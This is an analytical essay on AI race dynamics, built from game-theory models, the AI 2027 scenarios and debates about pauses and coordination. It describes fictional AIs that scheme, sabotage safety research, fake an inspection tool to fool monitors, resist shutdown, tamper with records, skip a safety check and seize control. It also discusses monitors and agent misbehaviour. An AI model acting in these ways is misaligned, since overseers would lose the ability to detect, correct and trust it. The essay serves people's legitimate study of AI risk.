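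Evenly matched teams in the Armstrong model face something very close to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equal teams with an enmity of 1 both choose total safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety slightly, it is certain to win and almost certain to succeed, which raises its expected payoff to nearly 1. The other team can then do the same. They undercut each other until neither takes any precautions, disaster is certain and both get nothing.

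Verification alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a team that knows its rival is being careful can win by being slightly less careful. The teams need something that makes racing less attractive, such as a penalty, which inspectors could help enforce by catching cheats. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a side races only because it fears the other will, so good evidence of the other's restraint removes its reason to race.

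Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. They assume, as people who favour racing usually do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it if its developers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government. Winning such a race would therefore be much worse than having no race.

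Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%, the point at which both choices have an expected payoff of about 1.1. They conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still work.

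The low threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. If the country that holds back alone gets −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 72%. People who think that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence will probably find −20 more realistic.

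In another example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds superintelligence, but it would hold back if inspections could reduce the 20% to below 10%. Inspections could be enough only because the United States in this example wants only to avoid the worst outcome. A government that also wanted military dominance or rapid economic growth might build superintelligence even if it were sure that China would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

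### How the level of risk changes the game

Much of this disagreement may come down to how dangerous the players think AI is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that care only about profit. Further development makes a firm more profitable at its rival's expense but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm keeps developing whatever the other does when the risk is low, but stops if and only if the other stops when the risk is high. The same two firms can therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in something like a stag hunt as their technology becomes more dangerous.

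The switch may come very late. A firm has only its own profits to lose, so it wants to keep going alone as long as the growth rate of those profits exceeds the rate of disaster. If further development raises its profits at a rate of 30% a year, the firm would accept a disaster rate of up to 30% a year, which is about a one-in-four chance of disaster within twelve months.

Company leaders describe preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are only weak evidence of a stag hunt, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather have everyone stop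 than have everyone race, and could sincerely say the same thing. The two games differ in whether a company would keep its promise to stop once its rivals had stopped.

Even firms that would both like to stop need to notice quickly when the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither will go past the point where it would want to stop alone. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is likely to be reckless and never stop. Faster news isn't always better, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

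This result is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of information. In the Armstrong model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn what their rivals have done and can respond. An agreement might therefore work better if it revealed whether a company has stopped training but as little as possible about how capable its models are.

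The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart once they have stopped, so the model is a poor match for the pauses of 2026. A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and resume whenever they like. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of it. A leader can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system already too far ahead of safety research remains risky.

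In this model, firms that respond only to the current state of the race will keep racing if the risk is low enough. If it is high enough, they will no longer ignore the danger and race at full speed. At risk levels in between, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Even a forecaster who knew the risk, the profits and the speed of safety research exactly could not tell which would happen, because that depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

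Secrecy makes pacing harder. A delay between developing a system and deploying it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices. AI companies use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, so their rivals may find out too late to respond.

### When regulating a race helps

Rules are most useful when developers would be better off being careful but won't choose to be. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) try to identify when this happens. They simulate a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategies. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings.

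In a short race, the final prize matters much more than income along the way. Suppose carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, developers are careless and better off as a group that way. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they become careful without regulation.

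The 33% comes from comparing a world of careless developers with a world of careful ones. Careless developers earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time if they avoid a setback, so a one-in-three chance of losing everything cancels out their advantage. The 78% is higher because careless developers also take prizes from careful ones. Two developers of the same kind split the prize, but a careless developer wins all of it against a careful one. Careless developers therefore win three times as much before counting their speed and risk, so only a very high risk deters developers from being careless.

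In a long race, steady income matters more than the eventual prize, and careful developers often do well. Han and colleagues find that regulators should encourage more risk-taking under some conditions.

These results apply better to an ordinary industry than to a technology that might kill bystanders. The researchers count only the developers' own winnings when they calculate what is best for the group. They got similar results when a setback hits other developers, but they still left out harm to people outside the race. If that harm were included, regulation would start to help at a much lower level of risk.

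### How well the assumptions fit AI

In the Armstrong model, somebody always builds the AI. Teams can choose how careful to be, but they can't choose to wait, so the model cannot represent a unilateral pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the model to support its claim that AI developers are stuck in a collective action problem, where individual choices add up to a result that nobody wants. The model shows how bad such a race could be, but it assumes that there will be one.

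It also assumes a single winner whose safety level is the only one that matters. In 2026, however, several companies sold models of similar ability, and agents from at least four developers broke into other organisations' systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, the race became more dangerous, because each side had less control over the outcome and less reason to be careful. But a company with the second-best model can still make a lot of money, so it loses less than it would in a race with one prize. That should make companies less desperate to win.

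Real developers also make many decisions over time, not just one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which countries can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A country that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can wait. A hostile country that is only a little behind has a chance of winning, but only if it skimps on safety. Extending a small US lead over China might therefore make China more willing to take risks. In the two-team Armstrong model, by contrast, a longer lead always makes the leader safer.

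People may also respond to falling behind in ways that a cost-benefit calculation would miss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers concluded that the unsafe choices depended on the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as on appetite for risk.

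The Armstrong model also assumes that players know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. AI developers don't know this, and they disagree about it. Their disagreement is dangerous because whoever underestimates the risk most has the least reason to slow down. Developers can also misjudge their rivals. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to work on an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

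Precautions don't always slow developers down, because the research that makes a system safer can also make it more useful. If developers would take many of the precautions anyway, a race is less dangerous than the Armstrong model implies. But Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger, because countries that had avoided its riskiest versions start to use them. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger.

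The hardest problem for forecasters is putting real numbers into these models. Armstrong and colleagues measure capability and safety on the same scale, and nobody knows how to convert months of progress to that scale. *An International Agreement* estimated in November 2025 that a US pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Six months could be a lead of 0.2 or 0.02 on that scale. At an enmity of 1, the leader's AI would have a 20% chance of working safely with the larger lead and 2% with the smaller.

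## What scenarios say happens if nobody slows down

Race models leave out who makes the decisions and what those people know. Scenarios include both, but only by committing to one invented course of events. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be lying to it. The story then splits into two endings. Its dates could be wrong even if its chain of causes is right, so the dates and the causes need separate tests.

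### From automated coding to a deceptive AI

OpenBrain's rivals start out three to nine months behind it. The company trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because automating research is the quickest way to stay ahead of these rivals and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By January 2027 its model Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, though it is no better than a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run. Safety tests suggest that if Agent-2 escaped, it could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but mainly wants to use it for research.

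In February, Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy Agent-2's weights in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. The theft gives DeepCent a model it could not have built in time and brings it so close to OpenBrain that any delay looks dangerous to OpenBrain.

In March OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in long strings of numbers instead of written text. These can carry over a thousand times more information, but people can't read them, so researchers lose their easiest way of seeing what a model is thinking. The other is a training loop in which a model uses a lot of compute to solve a problem and a new version then learns to reach the same answer quickly. OpenBrain uses both to build Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders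 at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments need compute as well as code. As the models get better at choosing experiments, the pace rises to 10 times in June and, with Agent-4 in September, to 50 times, or about a year's progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to succeed at research and keep growing, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor serve its own aims instead of OpenBrain's.

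The researchers find signs that Agent-4 is scheming, but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity detect it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to, but these tools also give false alarms. Other experiments show only that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss a scheming model, so the company can't rule scheming out. The forecasters think it very plausible that a real company would not catch such an AI.

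### The committee's vote

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The White House, which already fears OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, responds to the outcry by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Foreign leaders, who are demanding a pause, have no seat on the committee.

The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. They tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. To slow down and keep its lead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues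 at almost full speed.

If they slow down, committee members expect to lose the national lead and, according to the AI Futures Project's summary of the story, a lot of their own power. If they continue and the researchers are right, they could lose everything, but that loss is harder to foresee because experts dispute the evidence for it.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one branch and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two people changing sides would switch the ending. The forecasters wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The close votes therefore don't mean that they thought the endings equally likely.

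### The race ending

After voting to continue, OpenBrain adjusts its rules and retrains Agent-4 a little until the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then builds a fake inspection tool that gives accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president refuses because the United States is winning.

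By mid-2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories and hand over more control to their AIs. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the two AIs, though the public believes it will serve both nations. In mid-2030, when people get in the way of its expansion, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

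Human interests and technical assumptions contribute differently to each step:

| Step | Human interests behind it | Technical assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates its research | Staying ahead of rivals | AI can speed up algorithmic progress about 50-fold |
| OpenBrain adopts reasoning that people can't read | Better performance | Unreadable reasoning works much better than text |
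| Agent-4 develops hidden aims | Performance takes priority over honesty in training | Training that rewards apparent honesty produces lasting deception |
| The committee continues | Fear of losing the lead and personal power | Evidence of deception stays ambiguous |
| Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | Managers accept research they can't follow | An AI can secretly give its successor the aims it wants |
| The president rejects a pause | The United States is winning | Agent-5 can control the evidence that officials see |
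| The AIs take over | Both countries want better weapons | Rival AIs can make a secret deal, and their aims leave no room for people |

Self-interest explains OpenBrain's actions up to the committee's vote, and probably the vote itself, but it can't explain the extinction, because nobody on the committee wants to die. The extinction depends on the technical assumptions. If Agent-4 were honest, the same selfish people could run the same race and end up ruling the world. If Agent-4 were still deceptive but the committee were more cautious, researchers might catch it, as they do in the other ending.

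Some of the technical assumptions are much easier to test than others. Outsiders can find out whether companies adopt AI reasoning that humans can't read. The forecasters say their story would be importantly different and more optimistic if the AIs that automate research still thought in mostly honest English. Nobody can yet test how two superintelligences would bargain, and the forecasters compare predicting their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

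### The slowdown ending

When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI the aims its developers intend. The researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them the same questions. The copies can't coordinate their stories, so they contradict each other, and OpenBrain finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

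It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its reasoning, try different training methods and see which ones work. This produces Safer-2, which has the aims they intended. Safer-2 then helps them check a more powerful successor whose reasoning they can't read themselves.

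Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. China wants a mutual slowdown, but neither government trusts the other, and the talks end without an agreement. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to effectively shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies. OpenBrain makes up for its lost lead by buying most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. When some researchers ask for more time before superintelligence, OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. *AI 2027* admits in an appendix that this ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

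People survive and most become much richer, but a small committee decides whose orders the AI follows. The committee now has between ten and twenty members, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. Each member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for them to plot against each other. The 2028 election is mostly fair, but only because enough members vote to give both candidates roughly equal help.

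The forecasters don't think this arrangement could last. They expect the committee either to give up its power or to use AI to end democracy, in which case it could probably rule indefinitely. Solving alignment would make the AI obedient but wouldn't determine who controls it. Some members might alert Congress because they want power shared widely. Others might hold on to power because they fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes.

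### Three companies a month apart

In the original story, OpenBrain has no close American rival and Agent-4 lets people shut it down. Both assumptions are doubtful, since the leading AI companies are close together in reality, and an AI that can secretly steer a company's research might also prepare for being caught. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes both. Two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario keeps the 2027 dates for comparison, but it also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, so the two main changes don't fully explain how it ends.

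Competition at home pushes the companies to release their models too early. Some executives want more time to fix problems, but they lose to those who want revenue and a head start. A hospital network then uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, without reporting the danger it has detected to the engineers, and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress orders AI companies to submit their best models for government testing.

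Elaris has a reputation for reliability to protect, so it keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do, which slows it down. It eventually gives up that readability, but only after using NeuroMorph's research to avoid the bad behaviour it had seen in earlier tests. Its model, Elara-3, is trustworthy. When researchers become suspicious of Agent-4, the president has the two models test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 anyway. He gives up less by doing so than the committee would in the original story, because he has another model nearly as good.

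By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal it and has allied with DeepCent's AI. It publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen start using it, even though the United States offers to share 15% of its AI compute with countries that open their data centres to inspectors. Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war. The hostile AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they negotiate. They get three quarters of the resources of space, and humanity keeps Earth and the remaining quarter. Enforcing the accompanying treaty means switching off about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months.

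Rivalry therefore does harm in this story but also provides a spare AI. The Armstrong model, in which extra teams usually add danger, leaves out this benefit because only the winning team builds an AI. A spare is useful only if its developer was more careful or luckier than the leader. If all three companies had trained their models the same way, the president would have been using one deceptive AI to examine another.

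### Losing control without an AI takeover

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to journalists. In his July 2026 Windows on Theory essay, Boaz Barak worries that AI systems would do none of these things if a government told them to pursue its opponents. He also argues that legislatures and courts may be unable to restrain the executive because they have been slower to adapt to AI.

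*AI 2027* suggests that if a developer trained its AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that this might not even be illegal. It favors training AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Barak doubts that an AI's good character is enough, because a system working on classified material sees too little of the world to know whether it is helping with a coup. He wants to give the press, the public and official watchdogs strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could examine government secrets and then have its memory erased.

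Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that doesn't require any AI or person to scheme. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason, which is easy to overlook because it has always held, is that these systems can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content.

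About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. AI could do that work instead. Most people would then lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want.

Nobody has to intend this. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to a firm that lets AI decide. Employers pay taxes on workers and have to keep them safe, but they have few such obligations when they use AI. Young people avoid training for jobs that AI might soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI. A government that gets its money from taxes on AI profits instead of wages has less need to keep its citizens' support. The companies that gain from this can spend some of their profits on lobbying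 for more of it.

In the milder outcome, people get richer while their influence over the economy shrinks towards nothing, and rapid growth hides the change. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

This is the clearest form of business as usual, because every step makes sense to whoever takes it. It has little historical support so far, since labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on AI having that ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash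 or a hostile public could interrupt it.

A slower pace would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. It would give governments time to spread ownership of AI or share its profits in other ways, but firms would still have the same reasons to replace people. Barak expects democracies to act, because widespread economic pain would turn most voters against AI and force politicians in both American parties to respond. That depends on voters still having power when the pain arrives. Countries that live on oil revenue face a similar problem, with varying results. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

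### The case against takeover scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change the world the way electricity did, over decades. After a model improves, companies have to turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

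Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI doesn't gain control of a company or an army by being intelligent, because people have to give it that control. People have good reason to withhold it if the system is unreliable, and much of their future work may consist of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse rather than restrict who can build advanced AI, since restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands.

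This objection is a serious problem for the later years of *AI 2027*, in which two rival armies hand over much of their decision-making to AIs that are only months old. Even in the scenario, slow military purchasing limits the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026. The objection applies less to the events of 2027, because a company that uses its own AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators. It applies even less to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which humans could lose influence over decades.

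Barak expects faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he doubts that AI will turn against its makers the way Agent-4 does. He can't rule it out, and finds it more realistic than stories in which one AI suddenly escapes. He works at OpenAI, so he has seen a lot of evidence and has an interest in the conclusion. His main argument is that current models misbehave in ways related to the task, which he calls "bounded misalignment". A model might satisfy the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, or break common-sense rules in order to finish. It doesn't pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. He adds that current models can already carry out long plans. The summarised reasoning of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture ran to 125 pages.

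If he is right, AI can help to monitor AI. If each monitor has a 50% chance of noticing a problem and the monitors fail independently, at least one of five would notice it about 97% of the time. If they are all working together against their developers, adding more achieves nothing. Even for five honest monitors, the true figure is probably between 50% and 97%, because copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots.

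The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. The agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored looks like bounded misalignment, but hundreds of them cooperated in the attack. They all had similar tasks, so their cooperation doesn't show that a monitor with a different task would have joined them. The incident does show that bounded misalignment can do a lot of damage, as Barak accepts.

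Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well. If they don't, he expects a "hot mess", in which several problems combine, as they did before the First World War. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres, and companies reserve scarce compute for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bans the general release of new models, leaving the best AI available only to AI companies and the security services. This badly planned ban helps cause the race that people fear. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

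### Where the two sides differ

How fast AI can automate research matters partly because it determines how much progress a pause gives up. In *AI 2027*, models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in about a year, but the forecasters think it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. When AI makes progress 50 times as fast, a two-month pause gives up about eight years of progress at the ordinary human pace, assuming that progress doesn't hit a limit first. At twice the ordinary speed, roughly what METR found at Anthropic in late 2026, the same pause gives up four months of progress. A pause therefore gives up much less early on, when evidence of danger is likely to be weaker. Even people who expect progress to hit bottlenecks soon can accept a doubling, so it doesn't settle how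 fast AI can automate research.

The two sides also disagree about whether alignment gets harder as models improve. In *AI 2027* it does, because each model is better than the last at fooling its overseers. Barak pictures continuous improvement in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, since an exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence. If each generation of AI has 80% as much misalignment as the one before, about 11% of the original amount is left after ten generations. If each has 120% as much, there is about six times the original amount. These percentages are invented, but they show how a small change in each generation can decide the result. Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries. On the business-as-usual path, they may not invest enough or work carefully enough to do so.

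Slow institutions can protect people or endanger them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals, armies and regulators protect people by taking years to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the government responds dangerously late, setting up a committee only after OpenBrain has come to depend on Agent-4. Both could be right about different institutions, since an army may take ten years to trust an AI with its weapons, while an AI company can give one control of its research almost immediately.

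## How much time partial coordination buys

If the leading AI company stops alone, the time it has is limited to its lead over the next American company. If every American company stops too, the limit is their lead over the nearest Chinese company, which is further behind. Coordination adds time because fewer rivals keep developing AI. A treaty with China would stop most rivals, but weaker arrangements, such as promises between companies, outside inspectors or a US law, might still add months or years.

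### Five levels of effort

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover and how much time this creates for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
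| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of its own lead |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly doesn't share its concern | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

People would also use their time differently under each plan. Under Plan A, which the treaty in *AI 2040* resembles, they invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly. A company following Plan C doesn't have time for that, so it aims for a quick handoff, in which AI systems take over running AI research, including research on keeping later systems safe. Greenblatt expects that this handoff could be "janky". The team in Plan D tries to get as much safety research as possible from the company's models and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the most useful work is persuading more people to care.

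Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements about unprecedented events. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research and came second out of 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025, according to thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But doing well on questions that resolve within a year is little evidence that someone can estimate the chance of AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, is more pessimistic about the best case. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out his group's version of Plan A, though "catastrophe" may cover more than AI takeover.

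A forecaster can calculate the overall risk from such estimates by multiplying the risk at each level by the probability of that level and adding the results. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 points. A larger shift between neighbouring levels can cut it by more. If two neighbouring levels differed by only 10 points of risk, moving 10 points of probability from the worse to the better would cut the overall risk by one point. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though he thinks Plan A would be much safer.

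Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 falls between those two levels. Its delay of at least six weeks is a little shorter than the two-month minimum in Plan C. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others will follow, including people who lead work on making models more capable, according to Diario TI. That is much more than a small team. But Amodei calls these measures experiments and has not committed to them permanently.

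### When a careful leader would stop

Greenblatt and a co-author have since drafted what they describe as very rough advice for a company in the Plan C position. They assume that the company has a lead of one to twelve months and that its executives would accept a costly slowdown of several months.

They advise the company to save its lead and keep improving its models until the models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, if people could trust them to. Then it should stop making them more capable and use most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy and good at safety work. It should keep the rest because the AIs will also need time to proceed carefully after the handoff.

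The main reason to delay a pause is that better models also speed up safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast today and will make it 10 times as fast later. A three-month pause would produce as much research as humans alone would do in four and a half months if the company paused now, and in 30 months if it waited. Researchers could also study more powerful systems by then. But models may get out of control before that point, and the two authors accept some of that risk in return for more time at the end.

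They would stop earlier if the company had a large lead or could no longer keep its models under control. An early slowdown also makes sense if the company's security is poor and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. In that case, the company loses almost nothing by slowing down, because there is less to leak. Anthropic's delay comes earlier than the general advice suggests, but this exception may apply. The company is using the time partly to protect its model weights, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

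A careful leader could also use its AI to gain more time. It might develop better ways of verifying an international agreement, for example, or demonstrate the dangers to governments that doubt them. If this worked, a company that started on Plan C could move to Plan B or even Plan A. A more drastic option is to let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever is in front. Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that chief executives would agree to this, and a rival might not use the results.

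They think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the advice, and they expect real companies to do worse. Companies will probably keep improving their models past the point where they should stop, without ever deliberately deciding to hand over control. People will become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing.

### How close the followers are

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These are an insider's estimates, and the gaps are hard to measure because a company's best model may be unreleased. If "a few months" means three and Anthropic is in front, its six-week delay gives up half of its lead over the next American company. If the American companies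 all delayed by six weeks together, Anthropic would keep that lead, and the delay would give up only 12% to 23% of the American lead over China.

So far they have not done so. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

A leader can't delay by more than its lead without being overtaken, whether it stops or only slows down. If American companies work at half speed while a Chinese company six months behind them works at full speed, the Chinese company catches up after a year. In that year the Americans make only six months' progress, so they have been delayed by six months, just as if they had stopped for that long.

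In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. An American lead of six to twelve months would supply a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, slower Chinese progress or a wider lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to widen the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, strengthening protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

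Kokotajlo expects the safety work to take more than a year and isn't sure that a decade would be enough. A company can learn quickly from a failure it can see, such as the Hugging Face incident. But a misaligned model that understands its situation might hide the problem until it no longer has to, leaving the company with no incident to learn from. Kokotajlo also thinks developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Four stops of four months each would take 16 months, which is longer than the American lead by Amodei's figures.

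Developers can't recall freely downloadable models, so anyone can keep using and modifying them during a pause. A pause among the leading companies can still delay capabilities that no downloadable model has reached.

### Whether followers slow down too

The gap may be a poor guide to how long the United States can slow down before China catches up. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. This is one reason he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

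Followers can copy the leader by reading its research, distilling its models or stealing them. If the leader stops, they slow down only once they catch up and have to make progress on their own. Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind and matches the American pace by copying, but would progress at a third of that pace on its own. If American companies stop for a year, it catches up after nine months and is one month's worth of progress ahead when they restart. If it could match the American pace without copying, it would be three months ahead.

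In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a similar distinction. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially when judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further. A US government that cared mainly about safety could find this reassuring, but one that insisted on staying ahead would still have to resume development before China caught up.

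Kokotajlo's argument would look weaker if Chinese companies often discovered important methods first, or if they kept up their usual pace after catching up with a paused leader. The pauses of 2026 can't show whether they would keep up that pace. They lasted weeks, so a company six months behind would not have run out of things to copy, and the paused companies kept selling models that others could study.

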